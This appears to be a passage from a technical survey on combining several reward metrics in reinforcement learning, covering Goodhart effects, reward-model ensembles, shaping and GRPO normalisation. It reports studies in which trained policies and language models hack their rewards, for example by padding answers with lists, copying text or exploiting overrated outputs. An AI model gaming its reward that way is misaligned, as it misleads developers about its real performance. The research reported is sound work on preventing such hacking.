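Karwowski and colleagues looked for falls in true reward in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They made proxies by mixing a true reward with a second, randomly chosen one. True reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on their choice of environments and proxies, so it isn't an estimate of how often real training goes wrong.

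They also derived a rule for stopping in time. It needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop before the first step for which

proxy gain / change in visit counts < sin θ × length of the proxy vector

The proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour usually shrinks each time the policy reaches a new face. Once it falls below this threshold, at least one possible true reward within the angle θ would decrease.

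With the single rug-and-mat proxy, the threshold is 1. The robot gains 1.41 points per unit of change until its time runs out and 0.45 after that, which is below the threshold, so it stops with one clean rug. With four separate errors, the threshold is 0.5 and the gain after time runs out is 0.35. The rule again stops the robot at one clean rug, although continuing would have brought it to one and a half clean rugs.

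The experiments showed the same weakness. The rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small, so averaging should reduce it. But the designers have to know the angle, and they can't work it out from how well their metrics agree. If they underestimate it, the rule may offer no protection.

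### One extreme error can dominate an average

Variance is also a poor measure of how likely very large errors are, and these errors matter most to an agent that searches for them. An error is *light-tailed* if the probability of a large value falls at least exponentially with its size, as in a normal distribution. It is *heavy-tailed* if the probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose a metric overrates one output in a million by 100 points or more. If the errors are normally distributed, the average of four such independent metrics overrates only about one output in 10²¹ by that much. If the errors are instead heavy-tailed, with a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x, the average does so for about one output in 16 million. This is mostly because a single metric can overrate an output by 400 points, which is far more likely than all four making moderately large errors at once. Adding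 one heavy-tailed metric to several light-tailed ones also makes their average heavy-tailed, so an extra metric can introduce this problem.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what this means for language models. To keep a model from changing too much, designers usually subtract a penalty from its reward based on *KL divergence*, which measures how far its output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The paper proves that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise true reward to any level. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, but are no better than the original model.

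A policy can do this by behaving normally 99.9% of the time and otherwise producing an output that the reward overrates by a million points, which raises its average reward by about 1,000. With the 1/x³ tail, the KL divergence is only about 0.03, and averaging four independent metrics adds about 0.003. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, the same strategy would require a divergence of about 500 million, even with a single metric.

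Training may not find such a policy, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed. Rewards for 16,000 texts from a language model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for texts with extreme rewards, but the best one scored only about two points above the average and was extremely unlikely under the original model. Producing it 1% of the time would add about 0.02 points to the average reward, at a KL divergence of 13. They did not search all possible texts, and they expect that some future rewards, such as trading profit, could be heavy-tailed. Capping rewards removes the danger, but it would also leave a trading agent with no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

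El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how selective a person can be when choosing options by a metric. If the metric's errors are normally distributed, it remains useful even among its highest-scoring options, but becomes less useful as selection gets stricter. If the errors have a heavier tail than the goal, the metric and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top options, in which case further selection does harm. For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest selecting no smaller a top share than √(1/r² − 1), where r is the overall correlation between metric and goal. Under this rule, a correlation of 0.9 allows selecting roughly the top half, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

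Raising the average's correlation with the goal from 0.9 to 0.99995 would take about 2,300 metrics with independent errors. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the average's correlation with the goal could never exceed 0.95, and the rule would never allow selecting less than about the top third.

These results mostly assume that a metric's error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. If the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, raising the metric still raises the goal without limit. But the paper also constructs a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest. Selecting for the metric then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, because an equally large error then requires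 an even lower goal. Making extreme errors rarer is therefore not always enough if the remaining ones coincide with the worst outcomes.

Majka and El-Mhamdi leave the problem of combining several metrics to future work. They hope that suitable rules for combining metrics, helped by the natural reduction in variance, would make the result more robust. Variance reduction helps most when errors are independent and light-tailed, so a plain average seems unlikely to be enough.

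### Experiments with averaged reward models

Researchers began testing these ideas on language models in 2023, using ensembles of reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five much smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers. The five models differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement among people.

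One study compared the average of five reward models' scores with two more cautious rules: taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, all three improved the final true reward over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The average over-optimised when the labels were noisy, but the cautious rules showed no over-optimisation.

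Disagreement among the five models helps to explain this. During reinforcement learning with noisy labels, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the average, but only by about 20% when the reward penalised disagreement. The policy trained on the average was apparently finding answers that some models overrated. The cautious rules reduced over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced performance. Going from three to four models helped, but adding a fifth usually made little difference.

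In this setup, all five models learned from the same labels and started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether greater diversity among the reward models would help in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times, producing 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant and writing factually consistent news summaries.

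The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On the Reddit and assistant tasks, however, two models from different pretraining runs chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement further. Some of their errors were therefore separate, and averaging helped. For Reddit summaries with the largest models, best-of-n sampling beat the original policy's output this often, according to a larger reward model:

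| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Average of five models that share pretraining | 87.3% |
| Average of five separately pretrained models | 90.0% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a language model not trained on that data as the judge, ensembles still did better, but the judge's ratings showed more reward hacking in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

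Even the separately pretrained ensembles did not prevent five kinds of hacking. The assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original posts. Models trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble scored these changes higher, so the average did too. Ensembles helped relatively little on the factual task, perhaps because all the reward models rewarded the same strategy of saying less.

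Later work reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three separate output layers performed about as well as three full models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other ways to use fewer resources, such as training small add-on modules instead of whole models or averaging the models' parameters. These methods work mainly by sharing more between the ensemble members, which does not make their errors more independent.

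*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems without showing it the correct answers. The reward was the average log-probability that four models gave to the answer "Yes" when asked to evaluate a solution. One of the four was the model in training, and the others were fixed Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models, each from a different developer. Averaging made the reward smoother, and accuracy rose at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

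A heavy tail probably does not explain the hacking, because a log-probability cannot exceed zero, so no evaluator could add an extremely high score. It is more plausible that the evaluators shared weaknesses, though using the model as one of its own evaluators may also have contributed. Choosing evaluators with different developers and pretraining data was not enough to prevent hacking in this case.

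### Correlation before and during training

The list-writing assistant shows why shared error is hard to measure in advance. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers in the preference data, so the data gave little sign that every reward model would favour them. The errors had few chances to appear until training made lists common.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan) defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations that an ordinary starting policy encounters, so the correlation may not hold in other situations. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times under normal driving. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps to a motorway, so the traffic already on it moved faster while other drivers waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost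 never do this, so data on their driving would not have revealed the problem.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)

Both gains are in standard deviations under the starting policy. The χ² divergence measures how much the policy's visit counts have changed, giving extra weight to situations that used to be rare. The limit guarantees an improvement if the proxy gain per unit of √χ² is greater than √(1 − r²). If r = cos θ, then √(1 − r²) = sin θ, so this condition has the same form as Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule.

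Averaging four metrics instead of using one raises r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, from 0.71 to 0.89 if the metrics' errors are independent of each other, uncorrelated with the true reward and have the same variance as it. The required proxy gain per unit of √χ² then falls from 0.71 to 0.45, so the policy can change more before the guarantee no longer holds.

However, the guarantee depends on the actual value of r, which designers have to estimate. Suppose the office robot's proxy is perfect except that the robot overturns its bin on one night in a million, which raises that night's score by 100 standard deviations of the true reward and changes nothing else. The correlation is 0.995. If training makes the robot overturn the bin every other night, the proxy gain is about 50 standard deviations and the √χ² term is equally large. The guaranteed improvement is therefore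 zero, which is correct. But designers who check 10,000 ordinary nights will probably never see the bin overturned, so they would estimate r as 1 and conclude that the whole gain is real. Estimates of error correlations between metrics have the same weakness, because a flaw that all the metrics share may rarely appear before training.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising √χ² during training instead of KL divergence. The χ² divergence grows in proportion to how much more common a behaviour has become, while KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. In the example with the 1/x³ tail, KL divergence is about 0.03, but √χ² is about a million. They also measure how much the situations the policy reaches have changed, because small changes in individual actions can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, slightly lower insulin doses eventually left patients with dangerous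 glucose levels.

They tested the penalties in several environments, with these median true rewards (higher is better):

| Environment | Starting policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
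| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

For the language model, penalties on actions and on visit counts are equivalent, and the last two results differ by less than the variation between runs. The table shows the best penalty strength for each method, which designers would have trouble choosing without access to the true reward. Staying close to the starting policy can also rule out much better behaviour. In the pandemic simulation, training directly on the true reward achieved −2.65, far above any penalised policy.

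## When does an added reward make a task easier or harder to learn?

An agent stands at one end of a corridor, with a wall behind it and a reward at the far end, 20 steps away. It can step forward or backward. Until it has reached the reward once, it has no reason to prefer either direction, so it moves at random. Most of its steps undo earlier ones, and it needs about 400 steps on average to reach the end.

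A metric that pays for each forward step cuts this to 20 steps once the agent follows it. A metric that pays for each backward step sends the agent to the wall, and an agent that always follows it never arrives. Real learners also try other actions now and then, so the table gives the average number of steps for an agent that moves in the paid direction 90% of the time. (A step into the wall leaves the agent where it is.)

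| Corridor length | No added metric | Pay for forward steps | Pay for backward steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 12 | 5 billion |
| 20 | 420 | 25 | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 40 | 1,640 | 50 | 2 × 10³⁸ |

Doubling the corridor's length doubles the time with the helpful metric, roughly quadruples it with no added metric, and roughly squares it with the harmful one. Both metrics change the learning signal without adding information about the goal's location, which the designers already knew.

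### Crossing a plateau

Brockhoff, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *Do Additional Objectives Make a Problem Harder?*, proved similar results for evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to candidate solutions and keep the good ones. In their problem, a solution is a string of n zeros and ones, and the goal is the string of all ones. An awkward function scores the strings:

- The goal scores n + 2.
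- A *path string*, which has some ones followed by some zeros (such as 11000), scores n + 1.
- Any other string scores one point for each zero it contains.

A simple algorithm stores one string at a time. On each attempt, it flips each digit with probability 1/n and keeps the new string if its score is at least as high. Away from the path, the score rewards zeros, so the algorithm moves away from the goal until it finds a path string. All path strings have the same score, so they form a *plateau*, and the algorithm wanders along it as the agent wanders along the corridor. Crossing the plateau takes about n² moves, and each move takes about n attempts because the algorithm has to flip one particular digit and no others. The expected number of attempts therefore grows as n³.

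Brockhoff and colleagues then added a second objective. One string *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. They used an algorithm that keeps every string it has found that no other found string dominates, and picks one of them at random to change. It finishes when it has found every best trade-off, meaning every pair of scores that no string dominates.

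| Objectives | Attempts needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Plateau function alone | n³ |
| Plateau function and number of ones | At most n² log n |
| Plateau function and number of zeros | Exponential in n, almost certainly |
| Plateau function and its mirror image | At most n² log n |

An added reward that counts ones increases along the path towards the goal, but one that counts zeros decreases, so the algorithm returns to the wrong end and stays there. It can then reach the goal only by flipping at least a third of the digits at once. For a string of n digits, the probability of this is of the order of n^(−n/3), or about 10⁻¹⁵ when n is 30.

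The mirror image swaps the roles of zeros and ones, so its goal is the string of all zeros. The algorithm takes about n³ attempts to solve either function alone, but it finds both goals in fewer attempts when it optimizes the two together. This happens because strings on the first function's path are not on the second function's path, so the second function gives them a point for each 1 they contain. Each function's score therefore guides the algorithm across the other's plateau, even though their goals are opposites.

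### Breaking ties and creating conflicts

An added objective can break ties between strings that had the same score, giving the search a direction on part of a plateau. This makes the task easier if the direction leads to the goal, as when the algorithm counts ones, and harder if it leads away.

An added objective can also conflict with the old one. If the old objective ranks one string higher and the new objective ranks another higher, neither string dominates, and the algorithm keeps both. Losing the old ranking makes the task harder to learn if that ranking was guiding the search towards the goal, and easier if it was misleading.

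Counting ones gives the path a slope and also conflicts with the misleading preference for zeros away from the path. The algorithm can then keep strings with many ones and climb straight to the goal without using the path.

A new objective that changes no comparison between solutions has no effect on this kind of algorithm. For example, if two objectives rank all solutions in opposite orders, no solution dominates any other, and adding a third objective can't change that.

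The benefit also depends on how the algorithm searches. Brockhoff and colleagues studied a variant that flips zeros and ones equally often on average. This variant is impractically slow on the plateau function alone, but adding either of the two helpful objectives reduces the time to at most about n² attempts.

### What changes when the metrics form one reward

Reinforcement learning on a combined reward usually keeps only one policy. Summing the metrics also makes any two policies comparable, because either one has a higher total or they tie. This kind of training therefore does not get the benefits of keeping conflicting solutions.

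Suppose the simple algorithm, which keeps one string, maximises the sum of the two mirrored functions. A string on neither path earns a point for each 0 from one function and a point for each 1 from the other, so its total is always n. Only 2n of the 2ⁿ possible strings score higher. With 100 digits, that is about one string in 6 × 10²⁷, and the algorithm has nothing to guide it until it finds one by chance. Adding the two objectives together therefore makes the search far harder, even though keeping them separate made it easier.

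The weight on an added reward can determine whether it makes a task easier or harder to learn. If the designers add the number of ones to the plateau function with a weight of 1, every string away from the path scores n, so the score gives no guidance there. With a weight of 0.5, the score still leads to the path, which now slopes towards the goal, and the search takes at most about n² attempts. A weight of 2 also works, because the score favours ones everywhere. An algorithm that compares the objectives separately gives the same results at every positive weight.

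Summing rewards can also change the goal. When Brockhoff and colleagues' algorithm counts zeros as a separate objective, the string of all ones is still one of the solutions it has to find, however long that takes. If the designers instead add the number of zeros to the plateau function, the string of all zeros scores 2n, while the intended goal, the string of all ones, scores only n + 2. The algorithm then learns the proxy quickly, and the summed score doesn't reward it for going on to the intended goal.

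The running times do not apply to reinforcement learning either. They are the number of attempts particular algorithms need on an artificial function, while a reinforcement learning agent receives rewards along the way and can use them to estimate the value of later actions. In both settings, an extra reward can supply a direction where the original reward is flat, but that direction may be wrong.

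### Shaping rewards that preserve the best policy

Even the helpful corridor metric can be exploited. It rewards forward steps but doesn't penalize backward ones, so the agent can step forward, step back and earn the same reward again. Suppose each forward step earns 1 point, reaching the end earns 10 and finishes the run, and the discount factor is 0.99. Walking straight to the end is worth about 26 points, but going back and forth forever is worth about 50.

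Designers call the practice of adding rewards to guide an agent *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known shaping failures to rewards without a particular form. To use that form, the designers choose a *potential* Φ, a number for each state, and pay the agent for changes in it:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor. The discounted total over a run is

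(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the potential is bounded and equals zero wherever a run ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term depends on the starting state, not on the agent's actions, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

In the corridor, the designers could set the potential to the negative of the distance from the end. The first forward step then earns 1.19 points, and stepping back loses 0.80. Going back and forth forever and walking straight to the end both earn a discounted total of exactly 20 points in added reward. But only the agent that reaches the end collects the original reward, worth about 8.3 points after discounting.

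*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any change without this form, apart from rescaling the original reward, may make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who knows more about the environment can sometimes use other changes safely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) identifies all the transformations that preserve the optimal policies. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017) proved that, with several rewards, potential-based shaping leaves the true set of best trade-offs unchanged.

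A potential-based metric cannot correct a flawed original reward, because it preserves the best policy under that reward. If that policy exploits a loophole, a good potential may help the agent find the loophole sooner.

The guarantee also covers only which policy is best, not how fast the agent finds it. Many agents keep a *Q-value* for each action in each state, an estimate of the future reward from taking that action. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial Q-values include the potential. The potential therefore acts as the designers' initial guess about how good each state is. Shaping can speed up learning if the guess is good, but the agent has to unlearn a bad one. If the designers give the highest potential to the cells near the wall,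 walking to the end is still the best policy, but the agent may take a very long time to discover it.

### Using several shaping rewards

Designers may have several reasonable guesses and not know which to trust. *Multi-Objectivization of Reinforcement Learning Problems by Reward Shaping* (Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2014) turns one reward into several by copying it and adding a different potential-based reward to each copy. All the copies have the same best policy, so the agent doesn't have to trade them off and only has to decide which one to follow at a given moment.

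A simple option is to add the shaping rewards together with fixed weights. If each reward is potential-based, the weighted sum is too, so adding it doesn't change which policies are optimal. But the weights are the same in every state, even if different shaping rewards work better in different states.

In *Combining Multiple Correlated Reward and Shaping Signals by Measuring Confidence* (Brys, Nowé and colleagues, 2014), the agent learns separate Q-values for each reward. In each state, a statistical test measures how clearly each reward's estimates separate the available actions, and the agent follows the reward with the clearest separation. The method needs no weights, and multiplying a reward by a constant doesn't affect which reward the agent follows.

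They tested it on simulated traffic lights at four junctions, using two rewards that favour nearly the same policies: low average delay, and a large number of cars passing through. The weighted sum used tuned weights. These are averages over 100 runs, where a lower cumulative delay means that the lights performed better over the whole learning period:

| Reward used | Cumulative delay | Final delay (seconds) |
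|---|---|---|
| Throughput only | 32,617 | 55.3 |
| Delay only | 21,747 | 38.9 |
| Weighted sum | 21,154 | 38.8 |
| Clearest reward in each state | 20,927 | 38.6 |

Throughput was a poor reward by itself, but adding it to the delay reward reduced cumulative delay by about 3%. Choosing between the rewards reduced it by about 4%. The final delays were nearly the same, so the second reward mostly sped up the traffic lights' learning. The gains are modest, though the method also avoids tuning weights.

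In a second test, two predators learned to catch a prey on a grid. The original reward was given only for a catch, and the shaping rewards encouraged the predators to approach the prey, surround it and stay apart. Brys and colleagues report significant improvements over the alternatives in both tests. This approach relies on all the rewards having the same best policy. If they don't, as might happen with a reward for correct answers and a reward for short ones, switching between them could lead to behaviour that is good for neither.

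### Matching the reward to the learner

A shaping reward can help a beginner and do almost nothing for a skilled agent. The measure that Devidze and colleagues propose therefore depends on the learner's current policy. In its simplest form, it adds up the following product over all states and actions:

weight × (A(s, a) − average A in s) × (R(s, a) − average R in s)

A(s, a) measures how good action a is in state s, according to a *target policy* that already performs well. R(s, a) is the reward the designers are considering. Both averages are over the actions the learner currently takes in state s. The weight is larger for states that the learner and the target policy both visit often, and for actions the learner often takes. A reward therefore scores well if it is higher than usual for actions that are better than the learner's usual ones.

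Take one cell of the corridor, ignore how often anyone visits it, and suppose that a backward step is one unit worse than a forward step. If the learner steps forward with probability p, a reward of 1 point for stepping forward scores 2p²(1 − p)². This is 0.125 for a beginner that steps forward half the time, but only 0.016 for an agent that already does so 90% of the time and has little left to learn there. It is also 0.016 for an agent that steps forward 10% of the time, because that agent rarely tries the action that the reward would reinforce. Paying for backward steps gives negative scores of the same size. The original reward at the end of the corridor scores zero in every cell but the last. (Reward variance plays a similar role in Razin and colleagues' results on language models.)

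Devidze and colleagues describe a method in which a teacher recalculates the most helpful reward as the learner improves. They proved that for one simple learner, which always takes the action with the highest current reward, the number of rounds needed grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. The number of rounds does not grow with the number of states, so in this idealised case a 40-cell corridor would need no more rounds than a 20-cell one.

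They also tested the method on two navigation tasks in which only the final step earns the original reward. In one, the agent has to find its way between rooms, and in the other it has to pick up a key first. Further constraints kept the new rewards consistent with the original goal and simple enough to interpret, for instance by using the same reward throughout a block of nine cells. Agents learned faster with the adaptive rewards than with the original reward or a designed reward that ignored the learner's policy. The advantage was larger for a mixed group of learners, some of which initially tended to choose badly at doorways.

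The method requires a target policy and an estimate of how good each action is under it. A designer who has both has nearly solved the task already. But the target policy need not be perfect, and the method makes more sense when the aim is to teach someone else, such as the human students in educational games that Devidze and colleagues mention. They warn that changing the reward during training could make learning unstable.

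### Rewards arranged in tiers

A designer who cannot rate each action may still be able to sort states into levels, such as "something is broken", "work in progress" and "finished". Giving higher rewards for better levels often causes problems, even though it seems a natural way to use this information.

*Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues, 2022) studied a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, where reaching either ends the run. One set of rewards was −1 for the lava, −0.9 for each ordinary step and 0 for the goal. These are in the right order, but with a discount factor of 0.9, wandering forever gives a total of −9 and jumping into the lava gives only −1, so the agent has a reason to jump in. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of rewards with the correct order. In 90.5% of them, the policy that earned the most reward was worse than some other policy that reached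 the goal at least as quickly and reliably and avoided the lava at least as well.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025) scaled a mobile robot's rewards for speed, smoothness and staying on course from −1 to 1, instead of from −1 to 0, to discourage it from crashing immediately to escape further penalties. They also found that a collision penalty mainly hindered exploration and did not improve the final policies.

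Zhou and colleagues' solution for three tiers is to choose rewards that satisfy

r(bad) < r(ordinary) / (1 − γ) < r(goal)

The middle term is the total reward from staying in ordinary states forever. The rule makes reaching the goal better than wandering, and wandering better than a bad ending. They proved that under this rule, whatever the environment's dynamics, no other policy has both a higher chance of reaching the goal and a lower risk of a bad ending than the agent's. The rule does not settle trade-offs between the two, such as whether a 5% better chance of success is worth an 8% greater risk of lava.

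With more tiers, a stricter version of the rule makes the penalty for each tier much larger than the penalty for the next tier up. If the discount factor is 0.9, the rewards for six tiers could be −11,111, −1,111, −111, −11, −1 and 0. These rewards encourage the agent to reach higher tiers quickly and avoid falling back.

Zhou and colleagues trained an agent to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal in a grid. The agent learned faster with tiered rewards than with a penalty of 1 point per step. They also used the tiers as a potential to shape the step penalty. When the agent's Q-values started at zero, it learned orders of magnitude more slowly with this shaped reward than with the plain penalty.

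The cause was the added reward for staying in the same tier, γΦ − Φ, which is positive when the potential is negative. A learner that starts with estimates of zero and receives only penalties keeps trying new actions, because its estimates for the actions it has tried soon fall below zero. Positive rewards for staying put remove this incentive to explore. When Zhou and colleagues started all Q-values very high, the shaped reward did much better, though the tiered reward was still the fastest. So an agent can learn at very different speeds from two rewards made from the same information.

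Adding tiers usually sped up learning further, because the rewards then contained more information about progress. In a task with four connected rooms, however, five tiers worked best, and each increase beyond that slowed learning. Zhou and colleagues think this happened because they had scaled the rewards to between −1 and 0 to keep training stable, which made the highest tiers almost indistinguishable. In the six-tier example above, the same scaling would leave a difference of only 0.0001 between the goal and the tier below it.

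### Learning the task before adding other metrics

Designers often add metrics that describe how an agent should do a task, such as using little energy, and these can make the task harder to learn. Suppose reaching the end of the corridor gives 100 points, and the designers subtract 1 point per step for energy, while standing still loses no points. An agent that walks straight to the end scores 80. But a beginner that wanders there takes about 400 steps and scores about −300. It can improve most easily by standing still, and if it learns to do that, it may never discover the direct walk.

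In a *reward curriculum*, the designers train the agent without the energy penalty until it reliably walks to the end, and then add the penalty. Since 80 points is still better than zero, the agent has no reason to stop walking.

Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, tested such a curriculum on simulated robots. They divided the metrics into task rewards and behaviour rewards, and combined them as

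r = (1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward

In the first stage, w is zero. When progress on the task levels off, the method gradually raises w to its target. It also stores the two rewards separately for every past step, so it can recalculate the combined reward and reuse old experience.

| Test | Result measured | Full reward from the start | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot manipulation, w = 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
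| Mobile robot, average over three values of w | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Standard control tasks, w = 0.5 | Task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| Standard control tasks, w = 0.5 | Combined reward | 0.637 | 0.690 |

In the control tasks, the task reward rose by much more than the combined reward. Agents that trained on the full reward from the start could make up for failing at the task by collecting behaviour rewards. Some agents in the earlier experiments of Freitag and colleagues' 2025 paper earned most of their reward this way, including one meant to learn to spin an object with a finger. A chart of the combined reward alone would have hidden much of this failure.

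The timing of the switch mattered little, provided the first stage was long enough. Switching after 500,000 or 1,000,000 steps worked about as well as the automatic rule. Switching after 250,000 steps worked less well, but still better than training on the full reward from the start. Gradual and sudden switches also performed similarly. Freitag and colleagues suggest that this is because the task reward remains part of the combined reward, so the two stages partly push the agent in the same direction.

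A curriculum cannot help if the agent fails to learn the task in the first stage. It also makes little difference when the behaviour metric already rewards behaviour the task requires. For example, balancing a pole requires small movements, so a reward for small movements does not interfere with learning the task.

When w was 0.75, success in the manipulation tasks fell to nearly zero with and without the curriculum, possibly because the combined reward no longer favoured completing the task. In the corridor, if reaching the end gave only 15 points, walking there would lose 5 points overall, so even an agent that had learned to do it would score higher by stopping. The designers would have to change the weights, because changing the order of training would not help.

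These experiments used three random seeds per setting, and results elsewhere are mixed. Freitag and colleagues cite an autonomous-truck study that introduced reward terms in three stages and found this largely ineffective. Designers of a curriculum must also decide which metrics describe the task. That is easy for lifting a cube while saving energy, but harder for a language model's answer, where accuracy, completeness and clarity might all be part of the task.

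## How does policy-gradient training handle several rewards at once?

The training algorithm has to turn the scores from several metrics into one change to the policy. Language models mostly learn from these scores through *policy-gradient* methods. The model writes some answers, the metrics score them, and the algorithm makes the answers that score higher than expected more likely and the others less likely. An answer's *advantage* is how much higher it scores than expected.

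*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) is a popular method that takes its expectations from the model's other answers to the same prompt:

1. The model writes a group of answers, for example 4 or 16.
2. The algorithm adds up each answer's scores.
3. It subtracts the group's average total from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the totals are.
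4. It makes each word of an answer more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The third step gives the advantage:

advantage = (answer's total − group average) / group standard deviation

Four answers with total rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2 get advantages of about −0.78, −0.78, 0.26 and 1.31. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all prompts on the same scale, but it also discards information when each total combines several metrics.

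### Different scores, same advantage

Suppose there are two yes/no metrics, one for correctness and one for format, and the model writes two answers to each prompt. On one prompt, the first answer fails both metrics and the second passes one. The totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. On another prompt, the first answer fails both metrics and the second passes both. The totals are 0 and 2, but the standard deviation also doubles, so the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71, and an answer that passes both metrics gets no more credit than one that passes a single metric.

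*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalising each metric within the group before adding them up. The prompt with totals of 0 and 2 then gives advantages of −1.41 and 1.41, while the other prompt still gives −0.71 and 0.71. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that updates do not grow with the number of metrics. Without this last step, some training runs failed to converge.

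Within a larger group, GRPO does give an answer that passes both metrics more credit than an answer that passes one, as the group of four above shows. It loses the comparison between prompts, and it also ignores which metric an answer passed. Here is another group of four:

| Answer | Correct | Right format | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
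| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

The GDPO figures leave out the final rescaling. GDPO gives answer A the most credit because correct answers are rarer in this group than well-formatted ones.

By Liu and colleagues' count, GDPO can produce far more distinct advantages than GRPO. But the extra distinctions reflect how often the model currently passes each metric, so they change the learning signal without adding information about the goal. A designer who gives both metrics a weight of 1 has said that a correct answer in the wrong format is as good as a wrong answer in the right format, and GRPO gives those two answers the same advantage.

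GDPO also loses some distinctions between answers. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that each have a total reward of 1, two of which pass only the first metric and one only the second. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, although Liu and colleagues say the advantages would be non-zero. The first metric contributes 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and the second contributes the opposite values, so the sum is zero for every answer.

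### Metrics with a large spread

A plain sum has another problem, which Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had described a few months earlier. They proved that for a very large group and uncorrelated metrics, the correlation between a metric and the GRPO advantage is

metric's standard deviation / standard deviation of the total

If two uncorrelated metrics have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of 5.1. Their correlations with the total are 0.20 and 0.98, so the second metric determines almost everything the model learns. Ichihara and colleagues normalise each metric before adding, as GDPO does, but omit GDPO's final rescaling. With this normalisation, both correlations become 0.71.

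A large spread is not evidence that a metric is good. In one test, an agent chose among 50 options, and three metrics measured each option's true value with different amounts of noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 in the first metric, 1 in the second and 0.1 in the third. The second metric also subtracted a tenth of the first. Under GRPO, the noisiest metric had the most influence, and the agent improved slowly or not at all on the other two. It found a better policy faster when the algorithm normalised each metric.

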